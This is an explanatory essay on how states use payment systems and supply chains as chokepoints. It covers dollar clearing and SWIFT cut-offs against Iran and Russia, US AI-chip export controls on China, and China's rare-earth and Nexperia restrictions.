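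Suppose a Turkish importer owes an Indonesian supplier $1 million for palm oil. The importer's bank is in Istanbul and the supplier's is in Jakarta. Neither has an account at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, so each keeps its dollars at a commercial bank in New York, here called Bank A and Bank B. An account that one bank holds at another in order to make payments abroad is a correspondent account. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, explain how a payment in a third country's currency passes through such accounts. Here it takes five steps:

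1. The Istanbul bank takes the money from the importer's account and sends Bank A an instruction over SWIFT. The message gives the amount and names the importer, the supplier and the Jakarta bank.
2. Bank A subtracts $1 million from the Istanbul bank's account.
3. Bank A pays Bank B. If they use Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, the Fed moves $1 million from Bank A's account to Bank B's.
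4. Bank B adds $1 million to the Jakarta bank's account and confirms this over SWIFT.
5. The Jakarta bank credits the supplier.

The dollars stay in the United States. The Istanbul bank now holds $1 million less in New York, and the Jakarta bank holds $1 million more. Settling dollar payments between banks through accounts and systems in the United States is called dollar clearing.

Banks A and B could also settle through CHIPS, a private system that offsets payments against one another so that banks need less cash. According to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026), only 42 participants used CHIPS in 2025, and they moved an average of $2.01 trillion through it each business day. The average payment was about $3.2 million, so the palm oil payment would be small by comparison. In 2011, 52 participants moved $1.61 trillion a day.

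### Two places to stop the payment

The first place a bank can be cut off is messaging. If the European Union put the Istanbul bank on its sanctions list, as it did with Iranian banks in 2012, SWIFT would have to close the bank's connection. The bank would still have its dollars in New York, and it could ask Bank A to accept instructions by telex, email or telephone. That would be slow and open to fraud, and Bank A might refuse to take the trouble. Cipriani and colleagues note that a cross-border payment by telex often took more than ten messages because the texts had no standard format.

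The second place is New York. An American bank that receives the instruction has to check it against the sanctions lists kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). If the supplier is on a list, according to FFIEC's guide for American bank examiners, *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, Bank A has to carry out the order but put the $1 million into a separate, interest-bearing account rather than send it back. The importer has paid, but the money stays in that account until OFAC issues a licence, takes the supplier off the list or ends the sanctions programme.

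If the trade is forbidden but nobody on the list has an interest in the money, the bank rejects the payment instead of blocking it. The rules also apply when the American bank is only passing the money along. OFAC treats a transfer as blocked property if a listed person owns half or more of a company with an interest in the transfer, even if the American bank has no relationship with that company and does not know who owns it.

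Losing dollar clearing is usually worse than losing SWIFT. A bank cut off from SWIFT can send payment instructions another way, but it cannot move a balance in New York if the bank that holds it refuses to act. An order to clearing banks can also freeze money in transit, which SWIFT cannot do because it holds no funds.

If the United States sanctioned the Jakarta bank, Bank B would probably close its account. The Jakarta bank would then have to receive dollars through a chain of banks outside the United States. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago explains that each extra bank adds compliance checks and ties up cash. Without the Fed to settle the payment, a bank in the chain might also fail before it pays. Hong Kong has a system that settles dollar payments locally, but its users still need dollars, and a bank that handles dollars there may not want to risk its own New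 York accounts by serving the Jakarta bank.

SWIFT matters more than dollar clearing in that disconnection from it obstructs payments in every currency, while an American clearing order stops only dollar payments. Cipriani and colleagues report that at the end of 2020, 39% of the value of payments sent over SWIFT was in dollars and 37% was in euros. In trade finance, the credit that supports shipments of goods, the dollar's share was 86%. Losing SWIFT would hurt a country that exports mostly for euros more than these dollar figures suggest.

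The dollar network is also unusually concentrated. Matvos and Neiman mapped correspondent relationships between banks in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (2026) and measured each bank's position by PageRank, roughly the chance that someone following links at random lands on it. The ten most central banks account for 77% of total PageRank in the dollar network, compared with 51% for the euro and 52% for the yuan. Among banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents, 90% have one for dollars and 34% have one for yuan.

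### How American law reaches foreign banks

American law reaches the palm oil payment because Banks A and B have to obey it, even if the buyer, the seller and their own banks have no other connection with the United States. Older sanctions did not work this way. When the United States embargoed North Korea in the 1950s, it forbade Americans to deal with the country and froze its assets, but it did not restrict access to the payment system. The Treasury's main sanctions list had fewer than 1,000 entries in 2000 and now has nearly 20,000, including a growing number of banks.

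On 30 June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break American sanctions laws and to pay $8.9 billion (U.S. Justice Department, *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*). It had processed dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba while hiding clients' identities from American correspondent banks. France had no embargo on Cuba, but the payments ran through New York, so American law applied.

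Federal prosecutors counted about $8.8 billion of these payments. New York's financial regulator counted $190 billion, including $160 billion for Iranian customers, according to Export Law Blog. A change in the law probably explains part of the gap. Until November 2008 the Treasury permitted "U-turn" payments, in which money for Iran passed through an American bank on its way from one foreign bank to another. Prosecutors could not charge BNP Paribas for payments that were lawful when it made them, but the regulator could still object that the bank had concealed the customers.

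The settlement also barred some of the bank's businesses from clearing dollars through New York for a year, starting in January 2015. Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches* reports that the bank also could not act as a dollar correspondent for unaffiliated banks in New York and London for two years. A large bank can survive a fine of $8.9 billion, but it would struggle to keep its international customers without access to dollars. American officials restricted only part of the bank's dollar business, but that was enough to make the threat of a full cutoff believable.

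BNP Paribas had sent its payments through the United States, but secondary sanctions can also reach banks that do not. If a foreign bank handles a euro payment for a listed Iranian company, the Treasury can order American banks to close that bank's correspondent accounts, even though the payment involved no dollars. Congress authorized this penalty in its Iran legislation in 2010 and extended it at the end of 2011 to banks that deal with Iran's central bank.

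### Why banks drop whole countries

Banks often refuse more business than the law requires. This is overcompliance, and bankers call one common form of it "de-risking". Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from customers in a sanctioned country, and losing its dollar accounts would cost it $5 billion. If it has a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing those accounts through a mistake, the expected loss is $5 million a year, more than twice what it earns from these customers. The bank does better to drop them whenever it puts the risk above one in 2,500. This also saves the cost of checking each customer.

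The number of correspondent relationships was falling before the largest sanctions on Russia. Cipriani and colleagues report that the number of active correspondent banks fell by roughly 22% between 2011 and 2019, and the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* reports that active relationships fell by about 20% between 2012 and 2019. The value of payments grew over the same period, so a lack of business does not explain the decline. But these figures do not separate the effect of sanctions from that of rules against money laundering, which also make small, risky markets expensive to serve.

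Matvos and Neiman offer more direct evidence from 2021 to 2025. They studied Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, where Western governments sanctioned many banks but left others alone. The unsanctioned banks lost dollar and euro correspondents and turned towards the yuan. If sanctions affected only their targets, these banks should have picked up the sanctioned banks' lost business and gained correspondents.

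Sanctioned banks lost far more. The share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% before the United States and its allies sanctioned them to 28% afterwards, and the share with a euro correspondent fell from 85% to 22%. These percentages cover only banks that still reported at least one correspondent, so they may understate the losses. Sanctioned banks also lost yuan correspondents, presumably because Chinese banks have dollar accounts to protect. But more than a quarter kept some access to dollars, usually through longer chains of banks. Cutting banks off therefore makes payments slower, more expensive and riskier, but doesn't stop them all.

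### Iran, 2012 to 2016

In 2012 the United States and the European Union used both instruments against Iran. From 2004 human rights groups had asked SWIFT to remove banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, but it declined because no European law restricted their access. For Iran, the US and the EU changed the law or threatened to. In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that would let the president penalize suppliers of financial messages to listed Iranian banks. SWIFT said it would disconnect the banks once the EU clarified the rules, which the EU did in a decision on 15 March.

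The cut-off came with other measures. The EU agreed in January 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil from July. The American law of December 2011 exposed foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil to penalties, but exempted countries that significantly reduced their purchases. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. European buyers had taken about 600,000 barrels a day, so the embargo accounts directly for less than half of the drop.

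Estimates of the economic damage measure different things:

- The sanctions analyst Maria Shagina wrote in 2021 that Iran lost almost half its oil export revenue and 30% of its foreign trade after the SWIFT disconnection.
- The US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, said in 2015 that Iran's economy had shrunk by 9% in the two years to March 2014.
- Lew also estimated that the economy was 15 to 20% smaller than it would have been on its earlier path.

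None of these figures isolates the effect of cutting Iran off from SWIFT. The disconnection, the embargo and the threats to foreign banks came within months of each other, and Iran already had high inflation. Lew was defending his own department's policy, and his larger figure depends on assuming that Iran's economy would otherwise have kept growing steadily.

The talks are better evidence that Iran cared about SWIFT in particular. An interim agreement in November 2013 released some of Iran's frozen money but left its banks disconnected. The final agreement of July 2015 committed the EU to end its ban on financial messaging and mentioned SWIFT by name. In return, Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and give up nearly all of its enriched uranium before the relief began. Inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that it had done so, and SWIFT then reconnected the Iranian banks.

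American banks still could not clear payments for Iran, and large European banks mostly stayed away, which shows the importance of dollar clearing. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank complained that his country had gained "almost nothing" from the agreement. The following month the US secretary of state, John Kerry, met European bankers in London to assure them that legitimate business was allowed. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had previously run the Treasury's campaign to persuade banks to leave Iran, publicly rejected the idea of doing new business there. A few large fines can make banks avoid even legal business, and the state that imposed them may be unable to reverse this when it wants to reward the sanctioned country.

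### Iran, 2018

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018 and gave companies up to six months to stop dealing with Iran. The EU objected, stayed in the agreement, and in August updated a rule that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the American deadline passed in November, SWIFT suspended the newly sanctioned Iranian banks under American pressure, although no European law required it to. It cited the "stability and integrity" of the global financial system.

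The sanctions hurt Iran even though Europe opposed them. The rial lost more than half its free-market value during 2018. Oil exports fell less at first because Washington gave eight buyers temporary waivers, but they dropped much further after the waivers ended in May 2019. Many estimates put exports below 500,000 barrels a day by late that year, but Iranian tankers were switching off their tracking equipment, so nobody could measure exports reliably. In October 2019 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected Iran's output to fall by 9.5% that year, though later estimates of the decline were smaller.

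Iran began to exceed the agreement's nuclear limits in 2019. In 2012 Iran could get sanctions relief by making concessions on its nuclear programme, whereas by 2018 it had already made them and faced the same penalties. The economic damage was severe both times, so losing access to SWIFT and dollars cannot alone explain why Iran compromised the first time and resisted the second.

### Russia, 2022

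Russia was a much larger target, and Europe depended on its gas. The United States and its allies announced their main financial measures within days of the invasion of 24 February 2022. As Cipriani and colleagues record, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March. It disconnected three more in June, including Sberbank, which held about a third of Russia's banking assets.

The United States had already restricted Sberbank's access to dollars. On 24 February it gave American banks 30 days to close Sberbank's correspondent accounts, and in April it froze the bank's American assets. For more than two months, Sberbank could send messages over SWIFT but could not clear dollars in the ordinary way.

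The EU and the United States made exceptions for energy. The EU left Gazprombank, which handled many gas payments, connected to SWIFT. The US Treasury licensed energy payments involving several sanctioned banks and kept renewing the licence until March 2025. The exceptions protected European consumers, but they also kept money flowing to Russia, whose current account surplus exceeded $220 billion in 2022, a record.

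The freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves was probably the most damaging single measure. A country's foreign reserves are mostly claims on institutions abroad, such as deposits at other central banks and bonds held by custodians. Russia had about $640 billion in reserves, including gold, and the sanctions froze about $300 billion of them. The central bank still owned these assets but could not sell them to support the rouble. The freeze did not require disconnecting the central bank from SWIFT, because the institutions holding the assets were under the sanctioning governments' jurisdiction.

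The rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar before the invasion to about 120 in March. The central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, and the government made exporters convert 80% of their foreign earnings into roubles. By late June a dollar bought fewer than 55 roubles. This recovery was partly a sign of trouble, because Russians could not buy many foreign goods and so needed less foreign currency. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in Washington found that by April countries that had imposed sanctions were exporting about 60% less to Russia, and countries that had not were exporting about 40% less. Some of the 40% drop reflects caution among banks and shippers, but the war had also reduced Russian demand. Imports recovered later in the year as trade moved through other countries.

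Forecasters overestimated the fall in Russia's output. In April 2022 the World Bank expected the economy to shrink by 11.2% that year, and the IMF expected 8.5%. Russia's statistics agency first reported a fall of 2.1% and later revised it to less than 1.5%. A fairer comparison is with the IMF's January forecast, made before the invasion, of 2.8% growth. Output fell short of that forecast by four to five percentage points. Even this gap combines the effects of the sanctions and the war, and military production added to output without making Russians better off. Russia had also been preparing for financial sanctions since 2014.

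### The campaign against Iran in 2026

Financial pressure on Iran has continued alongside the war. European governments had by then returned to the American side. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of United Nations sanctions, which took effect at the end of September, when the EU also restored its own. On 24 August 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign that widened the threat of secondary sanctions. In early October the Treasury warned foreign banks that they could face sanctions without notice if they did business with Iran. Israel National News' *US Treasury warns foreign banks* (2026) reported that they could lose access to American banking.

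On 15 October the Treasury imposed sanctions on the International Development Bank for Investment and Finance in Iraq, which it accuses of giving Iran access to dollars. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Targets Iranian Financial And Charity Networks Under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) reports that OFAC also issued a temporary licence so that others could wind down their dealings with the bank.

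On 23 November the U.S. Treasury listed more than two dozen exchange houses, companies and individuals. Its *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran’s Global Shadow Banking Networks* describes how Iran gets around the earlier cut-offs. Iranian exchange houses control thousands of front companies, many in Dubai and Hong Kong, which send and receive money for Iranian clients. In the palm oil example, the importer might be one of these front companies. Bank A would see a Turkish buyer and an Indonesian seller, neither of them on its list.

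The Treasury's financial intelligence unit identified about $14.7 billion potentially tied to these networks between January 2025 and August 2026, according to JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people*. One large route, through banks in China to the United Arab Emirates, carried $2.6 billion. The 20-month total is less than 1% of what CHIPS handles in an average day, so banks screening for these payments are looking for something very rare. The figure could be too high, since some of the payments may be innocent, or too low, since it would not include well-hidden ones.

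Both governments have reasons to slant their accounts. Bessent called shadow banking the regime's "last financial lifeline". *US unable to cut Iran’s access to dollar-based banking services* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Iran could still move billions of dollars through intermediaries linked to American banks. Both claims can be true, since Iran pays more and loses some of its money on the way but still has ways to use dollars after 14 years of financial sanctions.

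### The dispute over Russia's frozen reserves

Around €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets remain frozen in the European Union, most of them at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors around the world. Reports of a European Parliament hearing in November 2026 differ on Euroclear's share. Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* gives €204 billion as of September, while Fakti.bg's *“Euroclear”: Russian assets affect confidence in the EU* gives around €185 billion.

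The EU already spends the income from these assets, but its members disagree about using the assets themselves. The assets have generated about €8 billion in extraordinary revenue, of which €3.8 billion has reached Ukraine, according to Fakti.bg's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations*. In December 2025 EU leaders failed to agree on a plan to use the assets, largely because Belgium feared the legal and financial risks, and decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead. In August 2026 four EU countries renewed the push to use them (Euronews, *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine*, 2026). On 18 November the European Commission proposed lending up to €45 billion more, while reserving a right to use the Russian assets to repay the loans.

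Supporters of using Russia's frozen assets argue that Russia should pay for the damage it caused, and that taxpayers will have to pay otherwise. Euroclear replies that investors have begun to question whether Europe protects property, which could make it more expensive for European governments and companies to raise money. The campaigner Hugo Dixon has proposed moving the assets to an EU custodian and compensating anyone who loses money as a result. But when the Kyiv Independent asked how the EU would compensate Euroclear or Belgium, he had no concrete answer.

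Confiscation would also deprive the EU of a bargaining tool, because once it had spent the money, it could no longer offer to return the frozen assets as part of a peace settlement.

On 15 May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion roubles, then about $250 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026). Euroclear rejects the court's jurisdiction. In June it sued the central bank in Belgium to block enforcement, and it lost appeals against the Moscow ruling in July and October. Russian courts cannot seize Euroclear's property in the EU, but the central bank could try to seize the company's assets in countries such as China, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

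## Chips against rare earths: supply chains as chokepoints

A government can also cut another country off from goods that country cannot make for itself. Since 2018 the United States has done this to Chinese technology companies, mostly by restricting their supply of advanced chips. In 2025 China did it to the United States and other countries by restricting rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and the powerful magnets made from them.

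### Where the AI chip supply chain narrows

Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most AI systems, designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers use specialised software to arrange tens of billions of transistors on each chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC then makes the chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the finest patterns with light. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

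Only a few companies can do each of these jobs. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, credits Nvidia with more than 85% of the market for AI chips. The other stages are about as concentrated:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate share | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | three-quarters between them | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) |
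| AI chip design | Nvidia | more than 85% | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | 90% of the most advanced chips | Taiwan |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all, with SK Hynix above half in 2025 | South Korea, United States |

These shares measure different things and come from different years, so they are a better guide to how few suppliers there are than to any supplier's exact market position.

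ASML's machines matter because the light they use lets them print very small features. The smallest feature that one exposure can print is roughly 0.3 × the wavelength of the light ÷ the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. ASML's most advanced standard machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so they can print features of about 12 nanometres. Older machines use 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, which limits them to about 43 nanometres.

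The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese factories can still make fine patterns by splitting each one into several exposures on older machines, but every extra exposure is another chance to ruin a chip. If each extra exposure spoiled 1% of the chips, 20 of them would leave about 82% working.

### How an American rule binds a factory in Taiwan

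American export law covers American goods wherever they go. It also covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters need a licence to supply. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips because it calculated that they fell below the 25% threshold.

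The foreign direct product rule depends on the tools that made a product instead of the parts inside it. The rule dates from 1959, and the Commerce Department rewrote it for Huawei in May 2020. For a Huawei phone chip it worked like this:

1. Huawei's design company, HiSilicon, sends TSMC the design of a chip.
2. TSMC builds the chip in Taiwan, using some machines from American companies such as Applied Materials.
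3. American law treats the chip as a product of American technology, even if it contains no American parts.
4. TSMC knows that the chip is for Huawei, so it needs an American licence to ship it.
5. If TSMC ships it without a licence, the Commerce Department can fine TSMC or stop American companies from selling it machines, spare parts and software.

TSMC obeys because of the threat in the last step. Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, but TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments to the company in September 2020. The May 2020 version of the rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy standard chips from other designers. The Commerce Department closed that gap in August.

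Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by not asking who their customers are. The law firm Jones Day explains that "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable (*United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). In 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard disks, agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling drives to Huawei, because it had made them abroad with equipment covered by the rule.

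The foreign direct product rule works much like the threat to a foreign bank's dollar accounts. TSMC's sales to Huawei were legal in Taiwan, just as BNP Paribas's handling of Cuban payments was legal in France. But TSMC needed American technology and BNP Paribas needed access to dollars, and these were worth far more to them than the business the United States prohibited.

### From ZTE to the controls on AI chips

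Chinese companies got their first warning in April 2018, when the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, for seven years. ZTE had admitted to illegal sales to Iran, and the department accused it of lying about how it had disciplined the staff involved. ZTE relied on American chips, and within weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened at Xi Jinping's request. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board, and the ban ended in July.

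Washington also tried to keep Huawei and ZTE out of telephone networks. It restricted their sales in the United States and warned allies that it might share less intelligence with them if they let Chinese companies build their 5G networks. Drezner judges that these efforts had mixed success, partly because Huawei was already embedded in many networks. Cutting off Huawei's chip supply hurt the company more. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in late 2020, and its revenue fell by 29% in 2021.

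On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its chip export controls from individual Chinese companies to the whole of China. The new rules restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, as well as the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the aim as maintaining "as large of a lead as possible". In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed to add their own limits on chipmaking machines.

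The 2022 rules applied to a chip only if it met two thresholds. The first was a total processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second threshold was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, which the A100 also met.

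Nvidia responded with the A800, which was just as powerful but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it could legally be exported to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the data-exchange test with one for performance per unit of area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only 2,368 for processing performance but had fast memory, which helps when a trained AI model is answering users. In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory too.

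### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from the company's AI chip sales in China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, citing security fears.

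In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, which scores about 15,800, almost seven times as much as the H20. The formal rule followed in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), its conditions included third-party testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

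The number of H200s that reached China is unclear from the published figures. In July 2026 a US official told Congress that exports had been minimal. A House committee later released data showing that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*, though some approved sales may not have gone ahead. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter ending 25 October.

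On 17 November 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, the lost sales are only about 2% of its revenue, and its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips are still banned. Beijing was also holding up imports. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

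The reversals partly reflect a disagreement over what the controls are for. Fishman describes one camp in the administration, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, that wants to slow China's progress in AI, and another, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, that wants China "addicted" to American chips. A government that wants to weaken China should withhold the chips now, but one that wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan might do better to sell them so that it can threaten to cut off the supply later.

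### Evidence on whether the controls worked

The controls have made chips scarcer in China. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98% of capacity, and that buyers such as the AI company DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, another chip Nvidia had adapted to fit the 2022 limits, so careful engineering made up for some of the shortage.

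Smuggling reduces the effect by an uncertain amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to tell whether smuggling is a minor or major source of supply. American authorities have been investigating for more than two years whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted chips to China, and the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Washington is also posting export-control officers to its embassies, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

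Chinese companies also legally rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Estimates of how much of their computing power came from these rentals range from a fifth, in Miller's column *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, to about 30%. A rule announced by BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, now restricts the practice.

China has made progress with its own chips, but more slowly than its companies would like. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made without extreme ultraviolet machines. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei seemed to have a stock of processors that TSMC had made for another Chinese customer.

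Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its Cloudmatrix system connects 384 processors, while the competing Nvidia system has 72. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times says the $8 million Cloudmatrix rivals Nvidia's system on some measures. But each Cloudmatrix needs more than five times as many processors, which is difficult for China because it cannot make enough of them.

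Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market is further evidence of substitution. Huang said in May 2025 that it had dropped from 95% to 50% in four years. He was campaigning against the controls at the time, but a Hutong Research analyst later made a similar estimate of 55% for the whole of 2025. Even so, a company that still supplied more than half the market would be difficult to replace quickly, and Beijing's decision to hold up the H200s hurts its own AI companies.

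Washington cares most about the gap between the two countries' AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This does not show whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. The gap also reflects American companies' larger budgets and Chinese developers' ability to train on American models' answers.

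Miller, a historian of the chip industry, thinks the 2022 decision looks prescient because privileged access to chips is an important reason why American companies lead. Farrell is more sceptical. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a 2025 post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, he describes the controls as part of a bet that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, was close and that whoever built it first would win. A few years' lead would justify the lost sales and the damage to relations with China if that bet was right. Otherwise, the United States would gain little and China would have a strong incentive to build its own industry.

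Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a major influence on this policy, had begun to doubt that such AI was near, and Farrell took this as a sign of trouble. One man's change of mind is weak evidence about how fast a technology will develop, and AI has advanced quickly since. Farrell's description of the bet is more persuasive than his claim that it was failing.

### China's rare-earth controls

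China had a chokepoint of its own in the rare earths used in magnets. Electric motors, car sensors, wind turbines and missiles use magnets that contain neodymium, often with small amounts of dysprosium or terbium so that the magnets work at high temperatures. According to the International Energy Agency, in 2024 China did about 60% of the world's mining of these rare earths and 91% of the refining, and made 94% of the strongest type of magnet.

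In early April 2025 Trump imposed large new tariffs on Chinese goods, which soon reached 145%. On 4 April China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Licences came slowly, and in May China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant that month because it had run out of magnets, according to *Mutually assured recession*, a commentary by the Finnish asset manager Evli. Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan, and several European parts suppliers halted production.

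China gave up little income to do this. Fishman puts its exports of rare earths and magnets at about $3.4 billion in 2024. He also cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of America's neodymium supply would cost the US more than $600 billion. That estimate depends on a model of how a shortage spreads through the economy, and the 2025 disruption was too short to test the model.

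The United States soon made concessions. In May it cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China cut its own. Each side then accused the other of breaking the agreement, and Washington restricted sales of chip-design software, aircraft engines and ethane to China. It lifted these restrictions in early July, after talks in London, in return for faster rare-earth licences from China. Lutnick said allowing the H20 sales was also part of the magnet deal.

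The magnet shortage was one of several reasons for the American retreat. Tariffs of 145% had nearly stopped trade between the two countries, and Evli argues that the prospect of a Christmas without Chinese goods worried the administration. China had also stopped buying from American farmers, who matter in American elections. But Trump had imposed the tariffs himself and could have expected these consequences. The factory closures were a new problem, and the US is unlikely to have conceded software and chip sales just to restore imports of consumer goods.

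A larger confrontation followed in the autumn. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. On 9 October China announced export controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign-made goods. From December, a foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if it had made them with Chinese rare-earth technology. A German company selling a €1,000 component to an American customer could have needed Beijing's permission because the component contained €1 of Chinese rare earths.

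China's October controls closely resembled the American rules, but with a threshold of 0.1% instead of 25%. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, the United States suspended its ownership rule, and Trump halved another tariff. The April licensing system stayed in place.

China has since extended the pause until 10 January 2027, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It has also paused, until 27 January, its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) puts China's share of primary gallium production at 99% and its share of mined antimony at 36%. If the ban returned, American buyers could probably replace Chinese antimony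 more easily than Chinese gallium.

The truce is fragile. The new American rule on renting chips came out days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China could retaliate just by letting a suspension expire, as The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* points out. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also cite an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as risks to the truce.

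### Nexperia and the cheap chips in cars

Simple technology can also be a chokepoint. Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes basic chips that often cost a few cents each, and cars contain hundreds of them. It makes many of its silicon wafers in Europe but sends about 70% of its products to China, where a factory in Dongguan cuts up the wafers and packages the chips.

Nexperia's owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company the United States blacklisted in December 2024. The American ownership rule of 29 September 2025 would have restricted Nexperia too. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law, for the first time, to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. It feared that Wingtech's founder, who ran Nexperia, was moving its technology to China. A Dutch court then suspended him.

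On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. Carmakers could find similar chips elsewhere, but they had to test and approve each replacement before using it. China began granting exemptions after the meeting in South Korea, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. By then the Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the two halves of the company were still in dispute in 2026.

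Each government controlled only one of the two parts the process needed. The Netherlands could control the head office but not the factory in Dongguan.

### Suppliers that are not hubs

Farrell and Newman separated network power from bilateral dependence, but their 2019 article counted supply chains among the networks that states could weaponize. A footnote cited news coverage of Huawei's suppliers as anecdotal evidence. *Weaponized Globalization* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), another article from that year, listed supply chains alongside SWIFT and the internet as systems on which most economies rely. Farrell and Newman did not work out how the theory would apply to a supplier.

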